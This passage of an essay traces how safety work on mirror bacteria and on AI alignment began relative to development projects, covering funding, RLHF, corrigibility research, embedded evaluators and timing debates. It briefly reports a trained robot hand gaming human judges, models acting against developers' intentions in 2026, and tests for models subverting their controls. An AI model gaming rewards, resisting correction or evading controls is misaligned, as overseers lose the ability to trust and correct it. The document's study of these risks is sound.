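All this extrapolates from separate molecules to a whole organism that does not exist. Adamala and colleagues said only that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

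### From grants to a warning

Chemists at Purdue University gave the first public warning in 1992, after one team reported making a mirror-image protein. They wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), they urged anyone hoping to make such organisms to consider this before starting. Hardly anyone did, and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says the argument still seemed almost entirely theoretical twenty years ago.

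In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in northern Virginia thinking up daring projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund. Mirror bacteria were a strong contender. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Glass later noticed that the group had included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Chemists and biologists also knew little about each other's progress.

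That year the NSF made two awards, to Neal Devaraj at the University of California, San Diego, and Farren Isaacs at Yale. The awards totaled nearly $4 million, including $2,814,014 for San Diego (National Science Foundation, 2019). UC San Diego announced in *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* that the researchers would also "assess the risks and rewards of mirror life".

Meanwhile Open Philanthropy, the funder that had reviewed molecular manufacturing, was studying biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe. In 2019 it began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, for biosecurity research that included mirror life. Accounts differ on who suggested including mirror life. Ornes says somebody at Open Philanthropy did, while The New York Times (2024) reports that Esvelt took his own worry to the funder. Either way, people looking for catastrophic risks raised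 the question of whether mirror life was dangerous, and the scientists at the NSF workshop did not know that anyone was asking it.

Esvelt described his concerns to Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then presented the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could refute it. By late 2023 the effort had become an organised attempt to prove the hypothesis wrong. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the NSF funding, took part and was embarrassed that she had not seen the danger herself. Glass joined after Relman and a colleague from Open Philanthropy visited him early in 2024. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he told Ornes. Adamala and her colleagues stopped their work on mirror cells.

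The group briefed the White House, the NSF and several foreign governments before it published anything. The article in *Science* appeared on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report on feasibility and risks. Devaraj and Isaacs, who had led the two grants, signed the article. It recommended a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria, along with limits on a few of the components they would need. It warned against relying on laboratory containment, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, or on designs that would make the bacteria dependent on artificial nutrients, because others could remove such safeguards.

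Open Philanthropy helped bring the group together, and a funder that pays people to look for catastrophic risks will sometimes get reports of risks that don't exist. But several members had spent years on work that gave them a reason to reach the opposite conclusion, and most say they began as sceptics. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than agreement among people whose job is to worry about catastrophes, though it rests on a literature search rather than an experiment.

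### Whether the 2019 grants were a visible project

The NSF awards fit the literal definition of a visible development project. They were public and had named leaders, and their stated aim was "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

The grants were also tiny compared with the cost of making mirror life. James Smith, who co-wrote the *Science* article, told 80,000 Hours that people put that cost at $500 million to $1 billion, so the grants would have covered less than 1 percent of it. According to the technical report, success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) puts the genome project's cost at nearly $3.8 billion, about a thousand times as much as the grants. Chinese, German and European funders also supported mirror biology, but the service could not verify how much China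 and the European Union spent. The NSF's record describes its award as a foundation for later work. The funded work looks much more like exploratory research than a programme to build an organism.

If the grants do count as a visible project, safety work and development began at about the same time, because Open Philanthropy started paying Esvelt in the same year and one purpose of the grants was to assess risk. The case then doesn't refute the claim that no safety work comes before a visible project, or the weaker claim that no funded safety work does. If the grants are too small to count, both claims are false, because no project has ever existed. The 1992 letter was only a warning, so it doesn't change either conclusion.

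The claim that the scale of safety work follows the project fits this case poorly on both readings. Between 2019 and 2025, the safety effort grew from a few people's background reading to a dedicated nonprofit and a series of international meetings. Over the same period, Ireland reports, funders and researchers scaled back or abandoned the projects aimed at mirror cells. In none of the earlier cases did safety work grow while the projects shrank. Chemists kept making larger mirror molecules, and other biologists kept working on ordinary synthetic cells, so the alarm may have followed progress in neighbouring fields. Something similar happened with recombinant DNA, but those biologists were worried about experiments a few months away.

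The project's members also did not learn from their work where the danger lay. Immunologists and ecologists had the relevant knowledge, though people usually expect a technology's builders to understand its hazards best, and no one had invited them. They could judge the danger before anyone had built a mirror bacterium because it is a reversed copy of an ordinary bacterium, which biologists know well.

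### Promises, recommendations and rules

The group that wrote the article set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, with Smith as director and money from Open Philanthropy, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others. More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in summer 2025, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. A September meeting in Manchester covered the "safety, ethics, and science diplomacy" of synthetic life, as Nautilus put it. The organisers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026.

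These discussions and the related lobbying have produced much advice. Ireland and Ornes between them describe the main responses, which differ a lot in how much they require anyone to do.

| Who acted | What they did | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 signers of an entreaty from the 2025 Asilomar meeting | Opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | Nobody |
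| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| Sloan, Renaissance Philanthropy and other American funders | Refused to pay for research towards mirror organisms | People who want their money |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse | Nobody outside its own funding |

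Ornes attributes the moratorium call to UNESCO as a whole, but Ireland traces it to the organization's advisory committee. The funders' refusals have the most practical effect, because work on this scale needs outside funding. But a foundation can reverse its policy at a board meeting, and a government or a rich individual could fund the work anyway.

Binding law is much more limited. The treaty against biological weapons would presumably cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon but not one made out of curiosity. One proposal is to use the treaty to ban mirror cells explicitly. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service asked whether American policies on dangerous pathogens and on screening orders for synthetic DNA could apply to mirror life, or whether agencies would need new powers. A week earlier President Trump had revoked the order that enabled the screening policy. A Ukrainian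 news article, *«Зеркальные» бактерии*, mentions restrictions under discussion in the United States.

The National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025. An essay in Think Global Health by two of the warning's authors had described the Academies' work as "an independent scientific investigation". That was a little overstated, because the Dialogues Fund had asked for the workshop, Smith spoke in the closing session, and the workshop did not try to reach a verdict. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the Academies' publication, lists differing points made by individual speakers. One wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop for a review. Another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. A third said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking.

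RAND, an American policy research organisation, went furthest in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that governments can't watch this technology develop and adjust as they go, because there are few reliable early signs and it might already be too late for containment when the first experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States approach China first, share its risk assessments openly and promise not to make mirror life, even if it suspects somebody else is trying. It also recommends starting work on legislation and treaties now, since both are slow.

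This reverses the reasoning that produced the atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls thought the best protection against a German bomb was an Allied one. A mirror bacterium that spread through the biosphere would also threaten the country that made it, so owning one first would protect nobody. RAND's strategy is advice from a think tank, and it isn't wholly independent of the original warning, because Matthew Nicotra co-wrote both.

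### The dispute over acting a decade ahead

Almost no one in this debate defends making mirror bacteria. Participants disagree about whether the danger is real enough to act on now, and about how much related research precautions should stop.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He is also unconvinced by an alarm raised so far ahead of the technology. He later told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger. He thought it neglected the immune system's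 ability to respond and the range of drugs that might help, although he found the long technical report more reasoned. Other critics point out that some sugar chains occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on pathogens, and that immune systems recognise both.

Esvelt replies that nobody has made a serious attempt to refute the central hypothesis. That is a bit unfair to the critics, who can't run the decisive experiment without making the organism everyone wants to avoid. But some of the dispute can be settled with harmless mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has run computer simulations which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. It has also listed open questions and is offering grants to answer them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, told Ireland that checking whether the immune system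 would notice mirror bacteria "shouldn't be hard" for someone with a laboratory and funding. If so, it is odd that a global moratorium was proposed before anyone had checked. Work on detection can also start early. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a technique that might detect mirror life.

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is more worried about the harm a ban would do. His laboratory makes mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and could therefore become longer-lasting drugs. *Mirror Life* (Turner, 2025) summarises a commentary in which Zhu compares stopping now to banning alternating current before electrification. Turner adds that people have feared disasters from a series of biotechnologies, starting with recombinant DNA, and that those disasters never happened. Turner would rather build safeguards,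 watch closely and let the research continue.

The analogy with electricity mostly fails, because Adamala and colleagues explicitly propose no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They do want some components off limits and governments to consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image materials, so Zhu's laboratory could reasonably expect more paperwork and a few limits on its research. Turner's appeal to history is weaker than it looks. After the 1974 moratorium, biologists could do recombinant DNA experiments under containment and relax the rules as the results came in. Watching closely is a good policy when early mistakes are small. Whether it is a good policy for mirror life depends on whether the warning is right, because if it is, the first mistake could be irreversible.

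Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe has a better answer to people who say it is too early. She asks what signs would show that it no longer was, and who is responsible for watching for them. Few of the people who advise waiting seem to have said. Her question is awkward for her too, because reliable signs are scarce, according to her colleagues' strategy. That is a reason to settle some rules in advance, but it also means nobody will know with much confidence when stricter ones are due.

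Mirror life nearly fits the profile Grace drew up to test early action on AI risk. The danger is unfamiliar, the argument is complicated, a ban would help mainly against this one risk, and feedback is scarce. Most of the ten-to-thirty-year range also lies beyond her fifteen-year mark. The exception is that eminent scientists, including two Nobel laureates, signed the warning, though for thirty years after 1992 the case would have matched the profile on that point too.

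The response to mirror life shows that people can organise against a danger at least a decade away, with no large project in sight, and persuade researchers to give up work they had hoped to do. Two authors wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. That is already more than Drexler achieved in forty years. It is unclear whether this has made anyone safer, because the organism may prove harmless or impossible, in which case the restraint will have prevented nothing. The restraint has also required little sacrifice so far, since nobody can make a mirror bacterium and no company depends on making one.

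Mirror ribosomes may pose a harder test sooner, because there is a respectable medical reason to develop them, which there isn't for mirror bacteria. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version might produce drugs more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop short of making one, but Zhu wants to go ahead. Fady would rather nobody made one but could accept it outside any cell if nobody ever took the next step. Even Ellington, despite his doubts, told the National Academies workshop that it might be a red line.

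## AI alignment before and after the large laboratories

The mirror-life case depends on whether two small grants count as a project. AI has had many projects, and whether safety work waited for one depends a good deal on which is treated as the start. People have tried to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, and one can defend start dates as far apart as 1956 and 2022.

### From warnings to research

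The British mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the earliest serious warnings in a 1951 talk. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The American mathematician Norbert Wiener was more specific, writing in *Science* in 1960 that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

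Wiener's sentence could still serve as a statement of the alignment problem. But none of these men followed his own warning with a research programme, and hardly anyone else started one in the thirty-five years after Good's article.

The group that eventually took up AI safety was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI aged 20, founded in 2000 with money from two donors. He wanted to build a superhuman machine as soon as possible. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document on giving such a machine good motives, and over the next few years he came to think that building one before solving this problem would probably be fatal. The institute made safety its purpose and later took the name MIRI, under which it commissioned Grace's study of Asilomar. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future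 of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied all kinds of threats to civilisation, including AI.

DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and OpenAI followed in San Francisco in December 2015. The first sizeable safety grants came between the two. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, according to the 2023 survey *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The institute divided most of it among several dozen research teams. One $1.5 million grant paid for a new AI research centre under Bostrom, according to *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*.

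In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which probably did more than any earlier paper to interest people who build AI in safety. The researchers asked what could go wrong with a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that was the quickest way across the room, cover up a mess instead of removing it, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might apply habits learned in an office to work in a factory. And because its owner could not check every decision, it would have to learn from occasional feedback. A graduate student could test each of these problems on an ordinary computer.

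### Three possible starting dates

The table measures the first sustained research and the first sizeable grants against three versions of the project.

| Start of the project | First sustained research, about 2001 | First sizeable grants, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a research field, 1956 | 45 years later | 59 years later |
| DeepMind, 2010 | 9 years earlier | 5 years later |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 21 years earlier | 7 years earlier |

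Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The workshop had Rockefeller Foundation funding and a stated aim of getting machines to simulate intelligence, so it just about fits the definition of a visible development project. If the first project is dated to 1956, the earliest defensible date, AI is not a counterexample to the claim that safety work never precedes a project.

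It does little to support the idea behind the claim, though. If visible projects prompt people to prepare, this one took 45 years to do so, and some much larger ones had no apparent effect. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, and the American military responded with its own programme the next year. Both were famous and expensive, but neither seems to have led anyone to study how to keep a capable machine working toward its makers' goals, probably because the machines never worked well enough to frighten people.

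DeepMind is a better candidate for the first visible project, since it was among the first well-funded companies with general intelligence as its stated goal. Safety work began nine years before DeepMind was founded in 2010, so it did not wait for the company. Funding did not wait either, but only because donors were already paying a handful of people at the Singularity Institute. DeepMind also kept quiet in its early years, and many outsiders first heard of it when Google bought it in January 2014. The large grants for safety work came a year later.

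The Singularity Institute could also be counted as a development project, but only under a very broad definition. In 2000 it was a named, donor-funded effort that publicly aimed to build the technology, but it had almost no staff and built nothing. A definition that included it would also include many people with little more than a website. If it does count, its safety work began about a year after the project did, which would fit the claim, and came from the founder's own second thoughts, much as Paul Berg's did.

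Most people outside the field would probably say the project began with ChatGPT. If it did, nearly all the safety work described so far came before the project. This starting date is the least favourable to the claim that safety work waits for a visible project.

### How much money

Nobody has kept one consistent account of AI safety spending. The totals for 2015 to 2017 in the table below come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which covers the whole field as it was then. The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from the 2023 survey, which counts only work on severe risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and jobs. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes the 2023 figure. The last two rows add up spending by the funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

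| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Spending by the whole field | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | Spending by the whole field | $6.56 million |
| 2017 | Spending by the whole field, forecast | $10.5 million |
| 2019 | Donors in the effective altruism movement | about $40 million |
| 2022 | Four charitable funds | a little over $100 million |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy alone | about $46 million |
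| 2025 | Eight funders | about $570 million |
| 2026 | Thirteen funders, expected | about $1.85 billion |

Double counting inflates the totals for 2025 and 2026, because some funders give to others. The largest row is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, plans to give in 2026 to work on catastrophic risks of every kind, and outsiders can't tell exactly how much of it will go to AI. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants. Even so, the growth is far too large to be explained by differences in what is counted. A single $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026 was nearly fifty times the whole field's spending in 2015.

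The later rows exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates this spending for 2023 by guessing the size of each team and multiplying by about twice the typical salary. The estimate for four companies was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Anthropic's team alone could have had from 10 to 40 people.

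### How many people and papers

*Safety Research & Resources* reports that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on governance and policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022 by the same method. The count covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, so it misses engineers at large companies or universities who do the same work under another name. 80,000 Hours, which includes such people, puts the total at "several thousand".

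The count has smaller errors in both directions. It lists 10 technical researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of them should be counted. It also lists one organisation twice.

A more serious problem is that the count gives each organisation a single headcount for its entire history. It lists DeepMind, for example, with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. This makes the early field look bigger than it was, so the reported growth rate of 21 percent a year in technical staff is probably too low.

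The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found roughly 30,000 papers related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, about 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output roughly quadrupled in that time. But its definition of AI safety includes much work on making ordinary software reliable, and alignment research is probably a small part of the total.

### Systems or funders

People who watched the field grow in its early years mostly credited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. The study of spending up to 2017, which AI Impacts republished, dates the fast growth from the book's release. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016) recalled that in mid-2014 Yudkowsky could still complain, with some justice, that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on the problem. Peter thought the book had set off much of the change since.

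As with nanotechnology, several things happened at once. Neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, and Google had bought DeepMind six months before *Superintelligence* appeared. Musk had invested in DeepMind before he recommended the book on Twitter and then paid for the first large grants, so we cannot tell from his case whether the laboratory or the book mattered.

The number of people and organisations working on AI alignment grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards. The change came before ChatGPT and coincided with GPT-3, a language model that impressed specialists but was unknown to most other people. Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI, started in 2021, as did several research nonprofits. Work on governance sped up later, around 2023, when the public and politicians had seen the systems too. In both cases, people seem to have responded to what they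 could see themselves.

Funding fits this pattern less well. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022 but only $46 million in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Some of the fall may only reflect timing, because its grants often pay for several years' work at once. But a donor simply reacting to visible systems would hardly have cut spending that year. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency company FTX went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI, and its charitable fund, which had given at least $20 million to AI safety that year, closed with it.

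Each funder's decisions matter a great deal because there are so few funders. The July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had all been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. The visible systems may well have persuaded existing donors to give faster, however, and Coefficient is more than doubling its giving in 2026.

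Some of the worry about AI came before the projects and helped to start them, which hardly happened with recombinant DNA or nanotechnology. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to leaving the technology to one company, and Anthropic's founders presented theirs in much the same way, as a safer alternative to OpenAI. The nearest parallel is Szilard's letter to Roosevelt. Projects and safety work are therefore linked partly because safety work helped bring about the projects.

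### Learning from human preferences

One early alignment method has reached nearly everyone who uses AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes how they trained machines to pursue goals that nobody had written down. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that fits the person's choices. If the scores are a and b, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so scores of 2 and 1 give 73 percent. The robot then practises to raise its score while the person judges new clips.

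The researchers taught a one-legged figure to do backflips using about 900 such choices between clips, which took less than an hour. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models by having people compare written answers. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained the same way.

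There is a fairly good case that this was early safety work that proved useful. The 2017 paper cites *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the worry that machines might pursue the wrong objectives. Its defenders can say that it solves part of Wiener's problem, since people often recognise what they want without being able to state it. The paper also showed that the method can reward behaviour that only looks right. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the training rewarded this because the person judging the clip approved of how it looked. Critics add that the method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which may have sped up the technology's development.

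The alignment researchers do not deserve all the credit. By 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had already trained software agents with direct human approval, because they wanted ordinary people to be able to teach machines. The 2017 work also depended on techniques for training neural networks by trial and error that DeepMind had made practical only a few years before, so the Singularity Institute could not have done it in 2001. The method came five years before the product that made it famous but seven years after DeepMind was founded, so whether it counts as anticipatory again depends on the starting date.

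### The mathematics of idealised agents

According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the field turned from forecasting towards technical work in 2014, when an online forum opened for research on the foundations of intelligent agents. MIRI's researchers studied perfectly rational agents as mathematical objects. They asked, for instance, how an agent should decide when other agents can predict its choice, and under what conditions it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

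MIRI's best-known result, from 2016, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, nobody knows whether some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7. The answer is fixed, but the sensible probability before calculating it is one in ten. MIRI described a procedure that arrives at such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements. It sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The procedure is far too slow for practical use.

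MIRI defended its approach with examples such as chess. In 1950, when no machine could play a decent game, the engineer Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly. Later programs used fast approximations of the search he described. MIRI argued that alignment research had not yet reached the stage of Shannon's paper. In its view, if researchers could not say how to build a safe agent even with unlimited computing power, they were confused about the problem in a way that faster computers would not fix.

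The argument is reasonable, but the technology developed differently. Companies make today's systems by training large neural networks, and nobody writes down the network's goals or its method of reasoning. Theorems about an agent with a clearly stated goal are not much help in understanding such a network. Drexler's followers had a similar problem after designing safeguards for assemblers. In 2024 MIRI prioritised policy and public communication and closed its agent foundations programme. The Future of Humanity Institute closed the same year.

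The programme has ended, but researchers still study one of its questions. In 2015 MIRI researchers and a colleague at Oxford asked how to design an agent that would let people correct it or switch it off. They called this property corrigibility, and found flaws in the obvious ways of making an agent indifferent to its off switch. Manifund reports that in 2026 a small fund for corrigibility research received more than 100 applications in its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them. Researchers who now use the word mostly work with trained networks, so they draw more on the original question than on the mathematics.

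### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers, executives and scholars to the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. The attendees produced 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people have since signed. Blue and Hogan count them among the first public principles for AI and think they influenced many later sets. But the principles are voluntary, and no agency has turned them into rules as the NIH did with the biologists' statement.

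The order of events also differed. The biologists' moratorium came before their meeting, but the AI researchers agreed on principles first. The institute did not call for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems until March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. No large company paused. By then the companies had products to sell and competitors to watch, which the biologists of 1974 mostly did not have.

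Blue and Hogan object that the meeting let the builders of a technology decide what the public should worry about. Their complaint that the principles are vague is hard to dispute. They are less convincing when they say that much of the meeting dealt with ways to get around regulation, because the session on law that they quote was about how legal systems and treaties could "keep pace with AI".

### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

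Governments set up their own institutions only after the public had used the systems. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. The American institute was part of NIST, the agency that had run the competition for new encryption. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute had about 75 people working on technical safety and governance that year, making it one of the largest groups in the field. It also runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute.

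Outside testers had a weaker position because, until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, complained about this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a wave of incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in response. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of the main companies called for slower development in September 2026, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Embedded evaluators are outsiders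 who work inside a company and can see much of what its employees see.

The companies had been highly visible for years by then, so the existence of a project does not explain the timing. The incidents explain it much better, just as the Exxon Valdez spill explains the timing of the Oil Pollution Act. Earlier work still helped, because METR and Apollo Research had been testing models since 2023 and the companies therefore had experienced people to invite.

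Anthropic moved first, in October, when it gave six staff of METR, an American nonprofit, desks, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

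The first major test of this came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and listed what it could not discuss, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

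OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's work is another use of an early idea, since theorists described this danger before any model was capable of it.

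Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the review.

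Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models, looks a lot like contract work. Cotra raises the more basic problem that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

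## Arguments for waiting and for starting early on AI alignment

The lack of settled methods that Cotra describes could support either side of the old argument about when to start. Researchers may have started too late to have the methods ready, or they may have been unable to devise them before there were capable models to measure.

### Hanson's case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that AI would one day be a large part of the world and that its risks would then deserve a fair amount of work. He objected to doing much of that work in 2019.

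Hanson's main reason for waiting was that people would know more later. He argued that nobody could yet describe what advanced AI systems would look like, how firms would buy them or where they would fit into the economy, and that people who usefully anticipate a problem generally have a concrete design in front of them. When his interviewers suggested building up a research field in advance, he asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it.

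As Hanson (2022) points out in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, another reason to wait is that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later. At a real return of 3 percent a year, for example, a million dollars invested in 2000 would have been worth about 2.1 million in 2025.

He also worried that if many people raised the alarm long before the danger was acute, the public might come to see such warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when they mattered.

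In a 2022 essay, Hanson describes the future he expects if AI develops as earlier technologies did. Many competing firms sell similar systems that improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending cars to passengers, the taxi firm notices quickly and replaces it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage by ignoring its owners, but people already know about coups and have ways to guard against them.

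### Gradual progress can still be fast

Hanson said his argument for waiting would fail if AI appeared suddenly in one place, already too powerful to control. In that case, people could prepare only beforehand, and since they could not predict the date, they would have to start immediately.

Hanson therefore asks how "lumpy" progress is, or how much comes in a few large jumps. Suppose the average forecast for advanced AI is 200 years. If one breakthrough will produce it at a random date, the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year, which is high enough to justify precautions now. If it needs thousands of small improvements, it will probably arrive fairly close to the forecast date and almost certainly not next year. Hanson thought progress had historically come mostly from small improvements. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every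 academic field the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations.

Recent measurements suggest that he was largely right about the shape of progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) rate models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. This length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the trend continued, 27 hours would become a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years, so even smooth progress could leave very little time for safety work.

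The trend may exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares popular extrapolations with internal company figures. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, he finds that the extrapolated length is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. A constant 33-fold gap would mean about five doublings, or a delay of eighteen months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer, though probably not the century or more that Hanson expected in 2019.

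The forecasts have also moved too fast for a plan that depends on them. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* reproduces data from the prediction site Metaculus, where the average forecast of the time until AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Someone who had planned to start work when the forecast reached fifteen years would have had little time to notice before it fell to five.

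One of Hanson's predictions has held up better. He told AI Impacts that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. Such signs appeared in 2026, when models acted against their developers' intentions without causing a catastrophe. This helps his case only if the signs came early enough for people to finish the safety work they prompted.

### Why no agreed alarm may sound

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a sign. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought that fear of looking foolish held people back more than doubt about whether there was a fire, and that a fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially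 acceptable. He argued that there would be plenty of warning signs with AI, but people could always dispute what they meant, so none would make acting socially acceptable the way a fire alarm does.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts could judge how far off a technology was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew in 1903. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely in 1939 and produced one three years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

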